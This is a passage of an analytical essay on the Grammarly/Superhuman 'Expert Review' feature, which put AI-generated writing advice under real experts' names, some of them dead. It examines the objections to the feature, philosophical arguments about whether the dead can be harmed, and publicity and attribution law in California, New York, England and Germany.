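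Grammarly might therefore have improved the comments somewhat by asking the model for an expert's view. But it could have asked for the view of "an experienced news editor" without naming Patel. The studies give no reason to think that a real person's name would add anything, and the advice might be worse if the model fitted it to the named person, as apparently happened when it tied a suggestion about headlines to The Vergecast.

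### How close can an imitation get?

Researchers made a more serious attempt to imitate a scholar before Expert Review existed. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on the writings of the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions for the study. The researchers collected four answers from the model to each question and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's own answers.

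Someone guessing at random among the five answers would be right 20% of the time. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, while people with no background in philosophy did about as well as chance. According to a later review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), the experts' advantage was smaller than anticipated. They could still detect something in Dennett's answers that the model's lacked, but the model tested is now very old.

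Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning. They asked writers with master's degrees in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same task. Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and the one they thought better written. The readers were 28 experts with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 members of the public with college degrees. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

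When the models were given only a prompt, the expert readers clearly preferred the imitations written by humans. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.16 for style. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so the experts chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. The general readers showed no preference on style and preferred the AI passages on quality.

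Fine-tuning reversed the experts' judgment. After the researchers trained a separate version of ChatGPT's model on the complete works of each of 30 authors, expert readers judged the AI passage closer to the author's style about 74% of the time and preferred its writing 58% of the time. General readers chose the AI passage 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. How much an author had written made little difference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal among expert readers, and reports that many of them, writers themselves, were deeply affected when they learned which passages they had preferred.

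If Expert Review relied on prompting, these results help explain why it could satisfy customers and appal the people it named. A student reading advice from "Kara Swisher" was like the general readers, who couldn't tell a prompted imitation from a skilled human one. Newton, who knew the real Swisher, was closer to the experts. The comparison is inexact because the models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate better from a prompt alone. Newton thought that chatbots' editing suggestions had improved significantly over the previous year.

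The experiments also involved an easier task than Expert Review did. Atwood's novels show how she writes, and Dennett's books contain his opinions on many philosophical questions, but few people publish their comments on other people's drafts. Stephen King is a partial exception. His book *On Writing* gives advice and reproduces some of his own corrections, so an LLM could draw on it to say something King might say. To imitate Patel or Gray, a developer would need drafts with their comments in the margins, and most of those are in the private files of their colleagues and students.

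## Why did the people named object, and what did the company answer?

Most of the objections to Expert Review would have remained even if its advice had been better. *It Ain't Me, Babe* (2026), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, discusses a clumsy sentence about Meta that Grammarly offered under Julia Angwin's name. The blogger thought the sentence's quality made no difference, because Angwin hadn't suggested it, agreed to lend her name to it or been paid for it.

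These complaints need different remedies. Grammarly could have paid Angwin and still invented comments under her name, or labelled every comment as AI-generated without asking her permission. Objectors often made several complaints at once, and the company did not always address the one it was answering.

It is unclear how many of the named experts objected. The morning after the shutdown, Angwin's lawyer, Peter Romer-Friedman, said he had heard from "40 to 50 people" who did, according to a Nieman Lab report that Caetano quoted on social media. That is a small share of the hundreds of people in the feature, but many of them presumably still didn't know they were in it.

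### Using names without permission

The television critic Maureen Ryan published *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026) on 10 March, the day before the shutdown. Ryan had written professionally since the early 1990s and had a bestselling book, *Burn It Down*. She argued that her name stood for a reputation that had taken decades to build, and that Grammarly took it even though small children learn not to take what belongs to others. The opt-out made her angrier because the company expected her to interrupt work on another book to tell it that using her name was wrong.

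Ryan's argument would hold even if the advice had been excellent and every user had known that AI wrote it, because she would still have had no say in whether her name helped to sell a product she despised. Others were in the same position. Newton remarked that the software seemed to pick the people most certain to hate it, including critics of the technology industry such as Shoshana Zuboff.

When The Verge asked Alex Gay about the experts, he gave Superhuman's first answer, that their published work was public and widely cited. This may explain how an LLM came to associate Zuboff with surveillance, but not why a company could put her name on its advice. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, the lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026) distinguishes copyright, which concerns the copying of creative work, from the right of publicity, a legal right to control the commercial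 use of one's name or likeness.

Shishir Mehrotra gave a better answer in his Decoder interview with Nilay Patel, when he said that treating every reference to a person's work as a use of their name and likeness would "break the internet" and Patel's business along with it. Patel had talked about Mehrotra on the podcast a week earlier without asking him. Patel replied that Mehrotra had signed a release before this recording, because The Verge's lawyers required one before he could use clips of a guest's face and voice. Mehrotra pointed out that the release covered only his appearance, and that Patel hadn't needed his permission for the earlier discussion.

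He was right about that, since journalism and scholarship would be impossible if people could forbid others to mention them. But Ryan and Angwin objected to a company offering a service in their names, not to being mentioned. The Verge had criticised Mehrotra in public, which is very different from selling management advice with his name on it.

*Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, accuses Mehrotra of turning every question about consent into one about quality. The transcript largely supports this. He apologised because the company had "under-delivered" for experts, and he said repeatedly that the feature was bad. He never said, there or in his LinkedIn apology, that Superhuman should have asked people before using their names in Expert Review.

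Patel asked Mehrotra whether it had never occurred to anyone at the company that people would be angry. Mehrotra responded by describing what the team had hoped to achieve. The essay concludes that nobody in a company of 1,500 people raised the problem. The interview doesn't establish that, and somebody may have raised it and been overruled.

### Implied endorsement and the disclaimer

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that putting scholars and teachers in the tool "implies endorsement or participation that was never agreed to". A student who saw Angwin's name on a comment might have thought she wrote it, or had helped build a system that gave advice like hers. Even a student who knew the words came from AI might have assumed she approved of the product.

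According to the legal information site FindLaw, Angwin worried that people who followed "her" advice and got a bad grade or a poor evaluation at work would blame her. An expert couldn't correct such a mistake, because she wouldn't know about the exchange.

The company answered that it had never claimed the experts took part. It described the suggestions as "inspired by" them and included a disclaimer of any affiliation or endorsement. Mehrotra went further on Decoder, saying that every link came with a disclosure and that the company clearly stated it had no relationship with these people. That is hard to reconcile with the reports of Newton and Bonifield, who had to look for the disclaimer. Mehrotra may have been counting the "inspired by" line, which users saw when they opened a suggestion.

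Kaag dismissed the "inspired by" defence as "garbage", but J.W. Brewer supported it in the comments on Language Log. Brewer argued that the phrase conventionally signals that the person named has neither authorised the product nor earned royalties from it. He compared it to film and television, where "inspired by a true story" implies less accuracy than "based on a true story". Brewer conceded that ordinary customers might not know the convention and that Grammarly's design might still have misled them.

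Another commenter, AntC, objected that Grammarly had attached particular pieces of advice to particular people, which goes further than claiming general inspiration from a group of authors. The comparison with films has another flaw. A film "inspired by a true story" credits its director and screenwriter, so viewers know who made it, but the only person named on an Expert Review comment was the expert.

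Grammarly could have corrected the false impression fairly easily by stating on each comment that AI had written it and that Angwin had never seen the draft or agreed to take part. This disclosure would also have made the comment much less attractive to a paying customer.

### Borrowed authority

Newton did not object to telling writers to use more sensory detail, but asked why Grammarly would "launder such anodyne advice" through the persona of John Carreyrou. He answered that many people would love to write like Carreyrou, while "no one is striving to write like Grammarly." Kaag made the same point about academics. In his view, using scholars' names was a design choice meant to make AI feedback feel "more credible and domain-specific."

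This objection concerns the customer as much as the expert. A writer can easily ignore a grammar checker's suggestion to open more dramatically, but the same suggestion under the name of a reporter who brought down a fraudulent company is harder to ignore, and might lead someone to rewrite a perfectly good paragraph. Bonifield thought Grammarly was free to generate as many writing tips as it liked, but objected to the "appearance of authority" the names gave them.

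None of the critics measured whether the names made users trust the advice more, but Mehrotra's explanation of why the team built the feature supports their view. He told Patel that people already ask ChatGPT and Claude what a particular writer would think of their work, because they want feedback from those they admire. If customers wanted that, the names were the feature's main attraction.

In its statement to Newton, the company gave a more respectable reason for showing names, saying it had designed the agent to help users "discover influential perspectives and scholarship". A student writing about online advertising who had never heard of Zuboff might benefit from seeing her name. But a reading list would introduce her just as well, without attributing advice to her that she never gave.

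Grammarly could not have answered this objection just by getting permission. If Stephen King agreed, for a fee, to put his name on generic tips, customers would still be paying for expertise they didn't get. To avoid that, Grammarly would have had to drop the names or make sure the advice drew on the work of the people it credited.

### The argument over attribution

Patel's interview with Mehrotra is the fullest exchange between the company and someone whose name it used. Both men knew the subject well, Patel as a former copyright lawyer and Mehrotra from running the product team at YouTube, where disputes over credit and payment are constant. They disagreed most sharply over whether Expert Review had attributed anything to Patel.

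Mehrotra argued that people who publish online hope others will use their work, link to it and credit them, and that crediting people requires using their names. He said Expert Review generated each suggestion from a specific work by a specific person and linked to that work, which was more than many AI products did. He thought impersonation would have been wrong, but said Expert Review was far from impersonating anyone.

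"You just made something up and put my name on it," Patel replied. He knew of nothing in his work that could have led to the advice about headlines, and he didn't see how the credit helped him. He suggested that an invented comment might even reduce what he himself could offer people.

Mehrotra compared the feature to a podcast host who reads someone's work and tells the audience what he takes from it. The host may get it wrong, Mehrotra argued, but nobody accuses him of stealing the writer's name. "But I'm not attributing that idea to them," Patel said. "That idea is clearly mine." Mehrotra insisted that Grammarly had been equally clear that its feature had produced the suggestion. Patel thought there was a meaningful difference between talking to a person and then reporting what they would probably say, and asking a chatbot to make something up. He said Mehrotra seemed unwilling to concede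 this, and Mehrotra confirmed that he was unwilling.

Mehrotra's example is a good one, because people often speculate about what others would say. A teacher may tell a student that George Orwell would have cut an adjective. The student knows this is the teacher's guess, can ask for the reasons, and can blame the teacher if the advice is poor. The disagreement is therefore about whether a user would take an Expert Review comment as Grammarly's guess or as the expert's opinion.

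A writing tool could quote a sentence from Angwin's New York Times essay about the lawsuit, such as "Like all writers, I live by my wits", with her name and a link to the essay. This would be ordinary attribution, because she wrote the words and anyone can check them. Nobody would seriously argue that the tool's maker needed her permission, although she might object if it put the quotation in an advertisement.

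The tool could also summarise a method Angwin had published. If she had written a guide to investigating technology companies, for example, the software could describe what the guide recommends, link to it, and suggest how its advice might apply to the user's draft. The software might misunderstand her, as a human commentator might, but the user could compare the summary with the guide and see where Angwin's advice ended and the software's began.

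The tool could also invent a comment and put her name on it. "Lead with personal stakes to boost immediacy" was not a quotation, and no one has produced a text in which she recommends anything like it. Users would have no source to check the advice against, and her name would credit her with an opinion she may not hold.

Expert Review mostly invented comments, but Mehrotra defended it as though it had summarised published work. His mistake is understandable, because some of the explanations attached to the comments, such as the one about Kishonna Gray's scholarship, described the expert's work fairly. Even in those cases, the advice was new and the expert had not given it.

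The story about Laura, the invented patient, is the clearest case. In an essay passage reproduced in *Sloppelgängers*, Angwin called replacing a fact with an imagined person "a deception that could end my career as a journalist."

Mehrotra also argued that attribution benefits experts because it sends readers to their work. This may sometimes have been true, since a user who saw *Bad Blood* in an explanation might have bought it. But the broken and unrelated links that Bonifield found helped nobody, and the links to archived copies of Verge articles took readers around the paywall, so The Verge, whose journalists' names were used, gained neither a visit nor a subscription.

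Getting the experts' permission would not have made invented comments accurate. Grammarly could have avoided the problem by quoting their published advice, presenting its suggestions as its own interpretation of their work, or having them approve what appeared under their names.

### Scholarship without the scholar

Claire Aubin, whom Winsome Marketing identifies as a postdoctoral fellow at Yale, objected that the feature treated scholarship as if a company could detach it from the scholar, and pointed out that these "expert reviews" involved no experts.

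A historian's books contain the results of research, but reviewing a draft requires fresh judgment. The reviewer may know of an archive that the student has overlooked, or notice that a fashionable interpretation depends on one doubtful letter. She has to decide which of several faults this student most needs to hear about. If the student disagrees, she can explain herself or change her mind. Software may do some of this, and better models may do it well, but the judgment would then be the software's, and calling it the historian's would be misleading.

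Patel said that even people find it hard to reproduce someone's judgment. His producers try every week to write introductions in his voice, and he edits their drafts directly. He called them "really good" at their jobs, but they still find it very difficult after years of working with him. Mehrotra did not disagree, and said that LLMs excel at "averaging what everybody says" and probably couldn't do anything as individual as Patel's work. He treated this as a reason to involve experts in making a better product, though for Aubin it would be a reason not to call the existing product an expert review.

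Some commentators nevertheless defended the general idea. Winsome Marketing criticised how Grammarly had carried it out, but thought that feedback modelled on great writers' principles was "not inherently absurd", since writers have always learned by studying masters. Brewer imagined a service that would edit documents to follow the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*, a popular American guide. Brewer considers those rules bogus, but argued that the service's owners should be able to mention the guide in describing the service without paying the authors' heirs, because Strunk and White never owned the rules.

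These are fair points against a broad reading of Aubin's objection. People have to be able to use an author's ideas without the author's involvement, as teachers do when they teach a book. The Strunk and White service works because customers can look up the published rules, but Patel has published no such rules for headlines. Without a written method, the software has to supply the judgment itself, and using an expert's name only hides this from the user.

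Kaitlyn Tiffany, one of the named experts, wrote in The Atlantic's *What Was Grammarly Thinking?* (2026) that the whole situation seemed "a little absurd" once the feature had closed. She thought it had become news mainly because people were anxious about whose skills would remain valuable, and about whether they were really as hard to imitate as they hoped. That anxiety may well explain why the criticism was so fierce, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. Tiffany herself called the feature weird and inappropriate.

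### No payment, and very little use

Patel asked Mehrotra three times how much Superhuman should pay him for using his name. The first two times, Mehrotra talked about attribution and impersonation. The third time, he said that experts would earn money if they built agents for the company's new platform. He never said whether the company owed anything for the names it had already used, or how much.

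Many of the named experts sell what Expert Review pretended to offer. Angwin wrote that her living depends on her ability to craft a phrase and make readers care. Ryan described friends losing their jobs or leaving writing because it no longer paid their bills, and accused companies like Grammarly of making matters worse. Tiffany noted that none of the experts had agreed to provide "uncompensated marketing" for an app that helps people write more legible emails.

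Newton complained, half-jokingly, that nobody had paid him for the expert reviewing his "AI clone" was doing. The company did not owe him wages, because he had done no reviewing himself. He has a stronger claim to a licence fee, the price a company would have had to pay to put his name in a product. That claim holds even if the advice was worthless, because his name was already valuable before the software produced any.

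The company answered that hardly anyone used the feature. Mehrotra said that the number of times it had shown a given name was "a very small number for basically everybody". Low use is a good reason for a low fee, especially since the subscription included many other tools, but it doesn't show that the company owed nothing or had the right to use the names.

Patel tried to get Mehrotra to be more precise about this. A company could offer a clear factual defence, that it had never shown Angwin's name until she went looking for it, or it could argue that it had shown her name and was right to do so. Mehrotra said the core of the company's case would be that Expert Review was normal attribution. On that argument, the feature would have been just as acceptable with millions of users, so its low use adds little to the defence.

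They also argued about what YouTube would have done. Patel couldn't imagine it offering to have Marques Brownlee, a popular technology reviewer, edit people's videos without paying him. Mehrotra answered that YouTube doesn't prevent people from copying Brownlee's videos, but that his team there had built Content ID, which finds copies and lets the owner claim the money they earn. He added that copyright differed from names and likenesses, and that someone could freely make a video about what Brownlee might say.

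The comparison doesn't help Superhuman much. Content ID notifies owners when someone has used their work and lets them profit from it, and Expert Review did neither. On YouTube, users did the copying, whereas Grammarly's own product put the names on the comments.

### How is this different from asking a chatbot?

Anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a draft as a particular writer would. Newton observed that the chatbot's maker won't ask the writer's permission, pay a fee, or even add a small-print note, as Grammarly did, saying the writer wasn't involved. He still thought Expert Review was worse, but found the distinction "narrower than I'd like it to be". Newton discloses in his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

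Mehrotra used the same comparison to defend the company. The best case for Grammarly is that it used the same models and was more open about it. Every large chatbot draws on what named people have written, but Grammarly told users whose work had supposedly shaped a suggestion and tried to provide a link. If critics attack only the company that names its sources, other companies will learn not to name theirs.

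The best reply is that Grammarly's software proposed the names itself and displayed them on the comments, so people who had never asked for Newton's opinion could receive advice under his name. When a user asks a chatbot to edit the way Newton would, the user has chosen the name and knows that the answer is an imitation, and the chatbot's maker has not advertised Newton as part of the service. Newton wrote that Grammarly took something that exists in every LLM and made it a product feature behind a subscription. He called this "a deliberate choice to monetize the identities of real people".

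Expert Review and chatbots overlap somewhat. Chatbot companies also charge subscriptions, a chatbot may suggest names when someone asks it to recommend a reviewer, and Expert Review at first let users type in a name of their choice. Grammarly's conduct was worse because it combined choosing people's names for the user, presenting them like the names of human reviewers and using them to sell the service. A chatbot company that did all three would deserve the same criticism.

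Mai Kuha, another commenter on Language Log, doubted that selling the imitation was the main problem. Kuha was disturbed that anyone might be able to imitate whoever they liked, even without making money from it. The blog's author, Mark Liberman, replied that satire also depends on imitating people. A rule against all unauthorised imitation would stop comedians from imitating politicians as well as stopping Grammarly from imitating writers.

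Newton objected more to the use of writers' work inside the models, where it influences answers without anyone knowing. He wrote that Grammarly "just had the bad manners to put my name on it." Removing his name from Expert Review would have ended the false credit, but the models would still have contained whatever they had learned from his columns.

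## What is owed to a scholar who has died?

Superhuman could apologise to the living experts and let them opt out. David Abulafia had been dead for about five weeks when Verena Krebs found his name in Expert Review, so he could neither object nor accept an apology.

He had also died recently enough that the discovery could hurt people who knew him. His death was sudden, and the Master of Gonville & Caius College wrote of "shock and great sadness". The college opened a book of condolence and promised to pass people's memories on to his family. His widow, Anna Sapir Abulafia, is also a historian of medieval religion, so she or her students could have come across his name in the software while working on their own drafts. It is unknown whether the family saw Krebs's screenshot.

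The feature had been running since August 2025, so Grammarly may also have used Abulafia's name during the last five months of his life, but nobody has shown that it did. Nobody seems to have published a comment written in his name either. The screenshot showed only that a user could choose him as an expert.

### "Digital necromancy"

Kathleen Alves, who teaches English at the City University of New York, called the feature "literally digital necromancy", according to Futurism. Hisham Zerriffi of the University of British Columbia suggested the name "NecromancerLLM", and others called the feature obscene.

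Necromancy means calling up the dead to question them, and Krebs had used the same image when she wrote that Grammarly offered to "summon" her colleagues. These posts were short and contained no argument, but their writers seem to have meant that a company had put a dead man to work for its customers, as though his death had made him easier to use. The word also suggests fraud, since a necromancer takes money for a conversation with someone who isn't there.

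Zerriffi added that "dead or alive, this is just wrong", so he evidently thought the feature would have been wrong even if Abulafia had been alive. If he is right, Abulafia's death might make no difference to the wrong, or it might make it worse. It might even make it less serious, because a dead man can't be embarrassed or lose work.

### Can the dead be wronged?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the classic argument that the dead can't be harmed. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BC, he argued that everything good or bad for us consists in sensation, which ends at death. He added that death is not present while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it comes. Epicurus wanted to cure people of the fear of death, but his argument applies equally to anything that happens afterwards. Abulafia had died by March 2026, so on this view Expert Review could not harm him, because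 he no longer existed to feel insulted.

The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that nothing can harm people unless they experience it. The other is that something can harm people only if they exist when it happens.

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the first assumption. He defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, the things they have a stake in, and argued that many interests don't concern experience. Suppose someone spreads a lie about a woman among people whose good opinion she values, and she never hears of it. Feinberg thought the lie harms her even though it causes her no distress, because she wanted a good reputation and hers is now worse. If she had died the day before, the lie would damage her reputation just as much, and she would be equally unaware of it.

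Feinberg first explained this by saying that some interests outlive the people who have them. The difficulty is that an interest has to belong to someone. George Pitcher offered a solution in *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, an article also published in 1984. He argued that we can think of a dead person either as remains, which nothing can harm, or as the living person who existed before death, whom later events can harm.

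Pitcher denied that this requires the present to change the past. He wrote that if the world were destroyed under Ronald Reagan's successor, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. The disaster would make that description of Reagan true without changing him. In the same way, a company's conduct in March 2026 could make it true of Abulafia, while he lived, that his hopes for his reputation would be disappointed. Feinberg adopted Pitcher's account in his book.

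Critics have found this argument insufficient. Joan Callahan argued in *On Harming the Dead* (1987) that we feel the dead can be harmed because we still picture them as they were when alive, and that concern for living people and for the things the dead valued explains most of our duties concerning the dead. Pitcher's view also has an odd consequence, which Feinberg accepted. If Expert Review harmed Abulafia, he was in a harmed condition for as long as he had cared about his scholarly reputation, perhaps since the 1970s, because of software that did not yet exist.

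This consequence is odd but not absurd. A man whose business partner has emptied the company's account is badly off even while he thinks he is rich, and learning the truth later changes only his opinion of his situation. Pitcher's account also explains why people make wills, and why breaking a promise to a dying friend seems to wrong the friend. Callahan can explain the general practice of keeping such promises, but she has a harder time explaining why a secret breach, which upsets nobody, would still be a betrayal.

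If Pitcher is right, the harm to Abulafia depends on what interests he had and how far Expert Review set them back. There is no public record of his views on AI imitations. Like most historians, he presumably wanted to be credited with his own judgments and not other people's. In *The Great Sea* (2011), his history of the Mediterranean, he gave more weight to human decisions than did the French historian Fernand Braudel, who stressed geography and slow change. A comment in Abulafia's name advising a student to play down individual choices would have contradicted his own book, whereas advice to "sharpen the opening" would have done him very little harm.

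William Strunk, who wrote the original *Elements of Style*, is a useful comparison because he died in 1946. If a writing tool told users to "omit needless words" and credited Strunk, the credit would serve his interest in being remembered for advice he did give. If the tool attributed an invented rule to him, Pitcher's argument would apply to him as much as to Abulafia. The eighty years since his death would not change whether he had wanted people to report him accurately, though it is harder to say how much he would have cared about readers so far in the future.

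Strunk's book also shows that using a dead man's name can be decent. E. B. White, Strunk's former student, revised the book for publication in 1959 and added a chapter of his own. He put his name on the cover beside Strunk's and explained in the introduction what he had done. Readers knew that a living man had made the changes and could blame him for them.

### Readers, relatives and the scholarly record

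Anyone who finds Epicurus convincing can still object to Expert Review on behalf of the living.

Readers are the most obvious victims. John Kaag complained in Times Higher Education that the feature implied the scholars had endorsed it or taken part, and his complaint applies especially to someone who has just died. A student in another country might easily have known Abulafia's books but not heard of his death, and so supposed that he had agreed to help. No student would think that of Strunk or of John Dewey, who died in 1952, but a student could still believe that Dewey's philosophy supported the advice under his name. That mistake is as likely with a philosopher who died long ago as with one who died last month, and perhaps more likely, since fewer people remember what he was like.

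Using a dead scholar's name can also hurt the scholar's relatives and colleagues. A grieving family should not have to discover that a company is offering the dead man's opinions to subscribers, even if the company meant no cruelty. The company could have avoided this by asking for permission, and it would have learned in the process that he had died. This objection is strong in Abulafia's case but has almost no force in Strunk's, because the people who mourned Strunk are also dead.

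Grief can't be the whole objection, however, because a company would then be free to use the names of scholars who left no family to be hurt or to defend them. Relatives may also disagree with each other or with the person who died. A widow who sold her husband's name to a software company might be going against his principles.

The third reason is the scholarly record, the published and archived work from which later scholars learn who thought what. A living historian can publish a correction when someone misrepresents her. Abulafia died in January 2026, so his record is complete except for any work he left unpublished, and he can't disown something added to it. Medieval historians have special reason to worry about this, since much of their work is deciding whether a charter or letter really came from the person whose name is on it.

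Expert Review probably did little damage to the record. Its comments appeared beside private drafts, and most users would have deleted them. A false opinion would enter the record only if a user repeated it, such as by thanking Abulafia in a footnote or citing his supposed view. The danger would be greater with a popular tool that kept its comments or let users publish them. The danger to Strunk's record would be small even then, because his advice fills a short book that anyone can check.

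The passage of time weakens the claims of the bereaved and makes readers less likely to think that the dead person took part, but it does not make a false attribution true. A reasonable rule would therefore be strict about selling a name in the years after a death, when the bereaved can be hurt and can be asked for permission. In Abulafia's case, five weeks was too soon on any view. The rule would let writers and software companies use the names of older figures, provided they made clear whose words they were offering.

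### Consent given before death

Researchers had been discussing AI simulations of the dead for some years before Expert Review, mostly with families in mind. A "deadbot" or "griefbot" is a chatbot that imitates a dead person using the messages, recordings or writings they left. In *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compared such data to human remains in a museum. They argued that companies owe it similar respect and should not treat it merely as a source of profit, even when relatives don't object.

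*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), by Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, uses invented cases to show what can go wrong with chatbots that imitate the dead. In one, a woman makes a chatbot of her grandmother with a free trial of a commercial service. When the trial ends, the bot starts recommending a food delivery company in her grandmother's manner. She feels she has let someone insult her grandmother's memory. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that a service get the agreement of both the person it imitates and the people who will talk to the imitation.

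Expert Review had neither kind of agreement from Abulafia's circle. It was cruder than a griefbot, and nobody would have mistaken it for Abulafia, but the business resembles the one in the story because both use a dead person's name to recommend a company's product.

A scholar could in principle settle the matter while alive. Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey proposed in *Governing Ghostbots* (2023) that people should be able to put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. A will could also give permission for imitation and name a person to supervise the result. Consent to one use would not cover every other use. A historian who leaves her papers to a library expects people to read and argue with them, but she hasn't agreed to let a software company give feedback on essays in her name.

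Most people die without leaving instructions either way. In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), Masaki Iwasaki surveyed Americans about a similar case and found them far more willing to accept a digital copy when the dead person had agreed to it than when she had refused. That supports respecting a stated wish, but it doesn't settle what silence means. Silence should count as refusal when a company wants to sell advice in someone's name, because the company can do without the name and the dead person can't complain. Silence shouldn't rule out quotation or criticism, since anyone who publishes a book invites both.

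### California and New York

Superhuman has its headquarters in San Francisco, so relatives seeking a legal remedy would naturally look to California law. Section 3344.1 of the state's Civil Code, set out in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), gives heirs a right of publicity that lasts for 70 years after the person's death. They can sue anyone who, without the heirs' consent, uses the dead person's name "on or in products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell goods or services.

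It covers people whose names had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, whether or not they ever used their names commercially. An academic could qualify. Abulafia wrote for general readers as well as specialists, and the use of his name in a paid product is some evidence that it was worth money. Strunk and Dewey don't qualify because they died too long ago.

Abulafia's heirs would probably still lose, because federal courts apply the law of the place where the person had their permanent legal home, or domicile, at death. The leading case concerned Diana, Princess of Wales. After she died in 1997, the Franklin Mint went on selling jewelry, plates and dolls with her name and picture, and the trustees of her memorial fund and the executors of her estate sued in California. In *Cairns v. Franklin Mint Co.* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the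 rejection of their publicity claim because Diana had been domiciled in Great Britain, where the law gave her estate no right of publicity.

The trustees had a respectable argument that California law now governed sales in California, whoever the dead person was, because the state had amended its law during the case to cover liability for acts "occurring directly in this state". The courts held that the amendment did not decide which country's law applied. The trustees also had to pay $2,308,000 towards the Franklin Mint's legal fees. Abulafia spent his whole career in Cambridge and was almost certainly domiciled in England, so his heirs would face the same obstacle. California's own courts are not bound by a federal court's reading of state law, but few families would want to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether those courts would rule differently.

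American estates have lost under this rule too. Marilyn Monroe's estate lost in 2012 because she had been domiciled in New York, which had no post-mortem right at the time, as Bloomberg Law's *9th Circuit* (2012) reports. The estate had claimed for decades that New York was her home, to avoid California taxes.

New York now has a post-mortem right under section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law. Its main prohibition has the same wording as California's, but the right lasts 40 years and, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, covers only people domiciled in the state when they died. That excludes Abulafia without a court having to decide which legal system applies. The law also excludes everyone who died before it took effect on 29 May 2021. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, found the date limit in a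 section of the bill that never became part of the code, and suspects that it was a concession to win the film industry's acceptance.

Both states have also passed rules about "digital replicas" of the dead, but these cover only highly realistic imitations of a person's voice or visual likeness. Expert Review showed a typed name above typed advice, so relatives would have to rely on the older rules about names.

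Registration would be a further problem even for the heirs of an expert who had died in San Francisco or New York City. In California, heirs can't recover damages for uses that took place before they registered their claim with the state, and in New York they can't sue over those uses at all. Superhuman closed Expert Review less than seven weeks after Abulafia's death. A family in that position would have had to register while still in mourning, when it had probably never heard of the feature.

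Washington State's publicity law, however, applies regardless of where the dead person was domiciled. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld that rule for sales inside the state, in a dispute over unlicensed Jimi Hendrix merchandise. Abulafia's heirs could therefore argue that Superhuman infringed his rights each time it showed his name to a subscriber there. They would need the company's logs to prove that this had happened, and the sum at stake would be small.

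The dead experts in the feature thus had different rights because of where they lived and when they died, not because of how Grammarly used their names. When bell hooks died in December 2021, she was living in Kentucky, which forbids the commercial use of a public figure's name for 50 years after death without the estate's consent. Carl Sagan lived in New York but died in 1996, too early to be covered by the state's new law.

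### England

English law has no general right of publicity for the living or the dead. A claim for libel ends with the person's death, and data protection law covers only living people. An estate might sue for passing off, which means misrepresenting goods as someone else's or as endorsed by them, but it would have to show that the scholar had built up commercial goodwill and that customers were misled.

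Historians have one better argument, which the coverage of Expert Review seems to have overlooked. Section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author, whether expressly or by implication. This right continues for 20 years after death under section 86, *Duration of rights* (2003), and the person's executors can enforce it.

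The politician and diarist Alan Clark used the same section while he was alive, winning a case in 1998 against the publisher of London's Evening Standard over spoof diaries printed under his name and photograph. The publisher pointed out that each column named the journalist who had written it. The judge found that many readers would still think Clark was the author, and that a correction had to be prominent enough to undo the impression the heading had made. A disclaimer on a support page would be a weak defence by that standard.

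Abulafia's executors would still have trouble applying the section to Expert Review. "Sharpen the opening" is too short to be a literary work, although a longer passage offered for insertion in a draft might be one. Superhuman would answer that users can see from "inspired by" that the expert was not the author. The section also applies only if someone has issued copies to the public, and a comment that one subscriber sees on a screen may not count. Above all, the executors would need an actual text in Abulafia's name, and no one has produced one.

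The British government may change the law. A House of Lords committee complained that creators could not challenge AI imitations of their style, voice or persona, partly because the UK has no robust "personality right", according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, a week after Expert Review closed, found existing protection against digital replicas inadequate and raised the possibility of a new personality right, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) expected a consultation that summer. The discussion has centred on voices and likenesses, so a new right would help people in Abulafia's position only if it also covered names and continued after death. It would be unlikely to apply to anything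 Grammarly did in 2026.

### Germany

German courts have gone further than English or American ones in protecting the dead for their own sake. The leading case concerned *Mephisto*, a novel by Klaus Mann whose ambitious and unprincipled hero closely resembles the actor Gustaf Gründgens. Gründgens died in 1963, and his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court left the resulting ban in place. It held that the state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death, even though the ordinary right to develop one's personality ends. The protection weakens as memory of the dead person fades.

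This comes close to putting Feinberg's view into law, since the court treated the dead man's standing as worth protecting apart from his son's feelings. It also gives a legal answer to how long protection should last, one more flexible than a fixed number of years. In 1989 the Federal Court of Justice applied the principle to two watercolours with forged signatures of the painter Emil Nolde. Nolde had been dead for more than thirty years, but the court held that an artist that well known was still protected against false attribution, and that the signatures had to be removed.

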